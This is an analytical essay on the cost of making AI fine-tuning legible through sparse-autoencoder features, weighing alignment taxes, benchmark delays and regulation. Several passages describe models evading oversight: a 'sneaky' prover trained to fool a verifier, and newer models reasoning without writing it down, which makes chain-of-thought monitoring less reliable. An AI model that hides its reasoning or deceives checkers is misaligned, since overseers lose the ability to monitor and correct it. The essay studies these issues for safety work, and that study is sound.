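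The experiment should also distinguish a multiplier on fine-tuning compute from one on pretraining compute. If a confined update learns more slowly but eventually matches the unconstrained one, the company can train it for longer. If fine-tuning takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, even a tenfold multiplier on fine-tuning would raise total compute by only about 9%. But if the confined update levels off below the unconstrained one, more fine-tuning won't make it match. The company would have to start from a better base model, and the multiplier would apply to pretraining compute.

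## Judging whether an AI company would accept the cost

A company that confined fine-tuning to readable components would lose some performance. It would also have to build and check a dictionary, run extra computation on every request, and delay the release while it did the work. Whether it would accept these drawbacks depends mostly on what its customers could buy instead. A bank with a narrow product might well accept them, but a company selling one of the most capable general models probably would not, unless the performance loss were very small or its competitors had to accept the same drawbacks.

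### The whole bill

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022), written while Leike was leading safety work at OpenAI, sorts the drawbacks of making a model safer into three taxes. A performance tax is the capability a model loses compared with one that skipped the safety work. A development tax is the effort and money spent on that work, including researchers' time, computing and payments to people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the time needed to make a pretrained model safe enough to release. The legibility tax is a performance tax measured against ordinary fine-tuning.

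Leike prefers to express a performance tax as extra computing at inference, when the model answers requests. If the safer model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer to regain its old score, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of the questions and one on the rest, the tax is 30%. (The essay gives 40%, but only three of the four attempts are extra.) This measure works only if more attempts can recover the lost performance. FSRL cut Gemma-2-9B's GSM8K score to zero, and more attempts don't help a model that never gets a problem right.

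A readable method can also raise the cost of inference, even if the model loses no capability. In FSRL, the adapter and the SAE's encoder and decoder all run on every token. On Gemma-2-9B, each of the three has about 59 million parameters, and together they increase the model's computation by at most 2%. On Gemma-2-2B, which has a smaller network and a wider dictionary, the increase is at most 17%. Leike guessed that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who reach a model over the internet can easily switch to a cheaper one. That guess is about prices, and it doesn't imply that a company could accept losing 10% of its benchmark score.

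Labelling even a large dictionary costs little compared with a frontier model. Writing and testing one label in the usual way takes 115 passages of text. If each passage has 100 tokens and the models cost $1 per million tokens, labelling 16,384 features costs about $190, and labelling the 16 million features of OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 costs about $184,000. These prices are assumptions, and the totals leave out training the SAE and finding the passages. Checking what each important feature does at the strengths that fine-tuning produces is harder, and people have to do some of it.

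Much of this work has to be redone for each new base model. A dictionary describes one model's activations, and even dictionaries trained on the same model differ from run to run, so a company can't simply copy the old labels across. Leike reports that the steps after pretraining took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3 but only three by the time of the essay, because the company could reuse data and code. A dictionary would allow less reuse. Written prompts are the exception, since prompts evolved on Qwen3-8B also improved GPT-4.1 Mini.

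Companies have accepted large development costs before. Leike's rough guess is that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. But customers could see the benefit. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, so the performance tax was negative for most uses. The cost of confined fine-tuning is harder to justify, because ordinary fine-tuning already gives customers a helpful model and the added benefit would be visible mainly to the company's auditors.

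Leike also expected most development costs to stay the same as models grew, which would make them a smaller share of a larger model's budget. The cost of dictionaries may not stay the same if a more capable model needs more features.

### Turning lost performance into delay

An executive may find a capability loss easier to weigh as a delay in months than as a few points on a benchmark. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In data from September 2026, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or one point every 26 days. A company whose readable model scored two points lower would in effect be selling a model from 52 days earlier.

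How many months of progress one point represents depends on how fast the field is moving. Among models without extended reasoning, the best score rose by only 6 points a year, so each point would represent about two months of progress.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, can be used to test the conversion from points to days, because their lag behind the best closed models can be measured in both. Epoch AI's data list Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with a score of 157.3, which was 5.2 points below Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time. The conversion turns 5.2 points into 134 days, and the first closed model to pass Kimi K3's score had come out 133 days earlier. The agreement is much worse on average. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed by 8 points and four months since January 2026, but the conversion would turn 8 points into nearly seven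 months. New records come in jumps, and each score is uncertain by several points. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, for example, runs from 159.3 to 165.8. A one-point loss may matter commercially, but a company could hardly establish it from the index alone.

The open-weight lag also suggests how much delay a leading company could tolerate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag on a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. If readable fine-tuning set the leading company back by 93 days, its model would be no better than one customers could download and run themselves.

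At 26 days per point, 93 days is about 3.6 points. Epoch's average gap of 8 points would leave more room, but the size of the gap depends on the index. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at launch. The lead over closed competitors is even smaller. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on Epoch's index in June 2026, it was 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI's best model, or about 20 days.

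FSRL's preference loss and DSPA's MT-Bench scores have no known equivalent in index points, so a developer would have to run the index's benchmarks on both the confined and unconstrained models. Even then, an average can hide a fatal weakness. If a model answers multiple-choice questions well but writes without spaces between words, it would be misleading to call it a few months behind, because the models companies were selling a few months ago didn't have that defect.

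A delay also differs from a loss of capability. Spending six weeks building a dictionary delays one release by at most six weeks, and by less if the company can do some of that work while it prepares its training data. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the compared scores earlier in private, so a company with a stronger unreleased model could absorb a delay that would ruin a company without one. The conversion also leaves out the benefits of legibility. If a readable update let a company catch one serious fault before release, that could be worth more than several weeks' lead.

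### What checkable answers cost

OpenAI has measured a related loss in capability, from making a model's answers readable rather than its training. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses "legibility tax" for the accuracy a model loses when it has to write solutions that others can check.

A model from the GPT-4 family was first trained only to get grade-school math problems right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from less heavily trained versions of the model.

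The remedy trains a much smaller model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The large model, the prover, then learns to write solutions that the verifier rates as correct. In its helpful role it earns a reward when such a solution is correct, and in its sneaky role when it is incorrect. The sneaky solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round, so the same trick is less likely to work again. After several rounds, people could judge the helpful solutions about as accurately as those of the starting model.

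OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that training for legible answers achieved half of the accuracy gain from training for correctness alone, a recovery fraction of 50%. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the two accuracies at 60% and 80%, a tax of 20 points. This is a large loss, but on a single kind of problem. It can't serve as an estimate for confined fine-tuning, because a checkable answer helps someone decide whether the answer is right but doesn't show what training changed in the model.

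Kim and Lee then nearly eliminated the loss by giving the two jobs to different models. They trained one copy of Llama-2-7b-chat, the solver, for correctness alone. They trained a second copy, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work for a small verifier without changing the final answer.

| Model | Accuracy on grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
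| One model trained for both | 22.3% |

Kim and Lee's version of OpenAI's method, in the last row, has a recovery fraction of only 27%. They acknowledge that the model had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

Some of the tax has moved to inference, because every answer now requires a second model to write a second solution. By Leike's measure, this translation could add as much as 100% to the cost if it were as long as the original. The translator only has to reach the same final answer, so it can present a clean derivation that the solver never used. That is acceptable for checking arithmetic but would defeat the purpose of an audit.

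Companies also monitor models by reading the reasoning the models write before answering. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, explains that this is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A company could try to keep more of the reasoning in writing by using a smaller model that reasons for longer, but it would have to pay for the extra tokens. Both companies went ahead with the more capable models, perhaps because they did not want to pay or did not know how to prevent the decline.

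### Whether opacity is worth paying to avoid

Some researchers think models don't have to be opaque. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards, and that doing so often doesn't reduce accuracy. Her argument is most convincing for tables of meaningful quantities, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Guide Labs has applied the idea to language models, where there is less evidence for it. Part of what its Steerling-8B model relies on is still unexplained.

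Others would rather inspect models trained in the ordinary way. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully decomposing a network into understandable parts. Lindsey writes that it now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned behaviour that the model does not put into words and finding the causes of incidents. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering by Google DeepMind's team.

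A monitor clearly appeals to a company because it takes nothing away from the model's abilities. But these decisions are only weak evidence against confined fine-tuning, because both teams were choosing research projects, not comparing two versions of a product. Companies have also shown some commercial interest in making training itself more readable. OpenAI discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, though talks commit a company to very little.

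The most pessimistic view is Leike's argument that companies in a highly competitive market can't take on significant alignment taxes unless someone enforces common standards. His example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with stricter safety limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had. The other two became more widely used, but Leike notes that the products differed in other ways too, so the limits may not have been the reason.

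This argument applies mainly to costs that customers notice, and is much weaker against a development cost that a company can pay out of its research budget. Its strength also depends on what competitors have to do. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* credits the researcher Paul Christiano with separating two responses to such a cost: getting companies to accept it, by persuasion or coordination, and reducing it through better methods.

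Regulation would help only if it addressed the disadvantage that deters companies. A rule that made every company wait three months before a release would offset most of the time lost to building a dictionary, because a company could build it during the wait. The finished model would still be less capable than an unconstrained one. A general requirement to keep models under human control would change companies' incentives very little if regulators also accepted ordinary monitoring. A rule that required readable updates would remove the competitive disadvantage among the companies it covered, but their customers could still download an unconstrained model from elsewhere.

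### A narrow product under regulation

Suppose a bank uses a language model to sort 100,000 complaints a year, and its regulator requires a reason for each decision. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model sorts 95% of them correctly. With a concept bottleneck, its accuracy would fall to 91.2% if it dropped by 3.8 points, the average loss that Sun and colleagues measured before they corrected the concept labels. The bank would then have 3,800 more errors a year. If each cost $10 to fix, it would lose $38,000 a year.

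With the opaque model, a clerk has to write every reason, which costs $100,000 at two minutes each and $30 an hour. If the bottleneck's concepts supply a draft that the clerk can check in 30 seconds, the cost falls to $25,000. The bank saves $75,000 on explanations and has a net gain of $37,000 each year, before paying for development. If errors cost $20 each, the gain disappears. These prices are invented, but the bank could measure each one in a short trial.

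The saving depends on the concepts being faithful. If they leak, the clerk will approve neat but false reasons, and the bank might be in more trouble than if it had given no reasons.

An adapter such as FSRL would suit this bank less well. The regulator wants to know why the model made a decision, and a confined update shows only what fine-tuning added to a base model that remains opaque. The adapter would better suit a company that has to describe every change to a product a regulator has already approved. For example, a maker of medical software might need to show that an update changed only the wording of its reports.

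Several of the drawbacks are small for a product like this. The bank can keep the same base model for years, so it needs to obtain the concepts or dictionary only once. Its customers do not choose a bank by how its model ranks on a capability index. The bank may also have few training examples, and DSPA scored higher than ordinary preference training with 250 preference pairs. Rudin's argument also applies here, because the bank might be able to sort complaints with a much simpler, fully readable model.

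### A frontier general model

Suppose that a leading AI company confines all its post-training to labelled features. Its model scores two points lower on Epoch's index, and the company needs six weeks to train, label and test a dictionary. Together these set the company back by 94 days, one day more than Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag. Building the dictionary in advance would save up to six weeks, but the two lost points alone would set the company back by more than twice the 20-day lead that Claude Fable 5 had in June.

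Two points is also an optimistic assumption about the loss, given how poorly the FSRL models wrote. A company that only wants to suppress a known habit can filter its preference data or change the reward instead. The main reason to accept the loss would be to find things the model learned in fine-tuning that nobody thought to look for.

The company could get that benefit without selling a confined model. It could train a confined copy on the same data, read which features changed, correct the data and then train the released model without constraints. Confinement would then not reduce the performance customers see, and the extra work would be limited to development.

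Leike's essay supports this use, because he would allow a much higher tax on AI systems that do safety research than on those that compete for customers. If the research would normally take 1% as much computing as developing the new model, a 1,000% tax raises that to 11%. Leike suggests that a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable, provided that the next model does not inherit a large performance tax, since those losses would compound over generations.

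However, a confined copy gives imperfect evidence about the released model, because the two can learn the same data through different features, as the disagreement between FSRL and DSPA suggests. If the copy strengthens a feature for flattery, the company has good reason to search its data for flattery. But the company still has to test the model it plans to sell, even if it finds nothing suspicious in the copy.

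A frontier company might also accept confinement for small corrections after the main training, such as removing a habit like the goblins a week after release. It would get a complete list of the features it had adjusted without confining the rest of post-training to the dictionary. It would still need to check the corrected model's longer writing before releasing the correction to customers.
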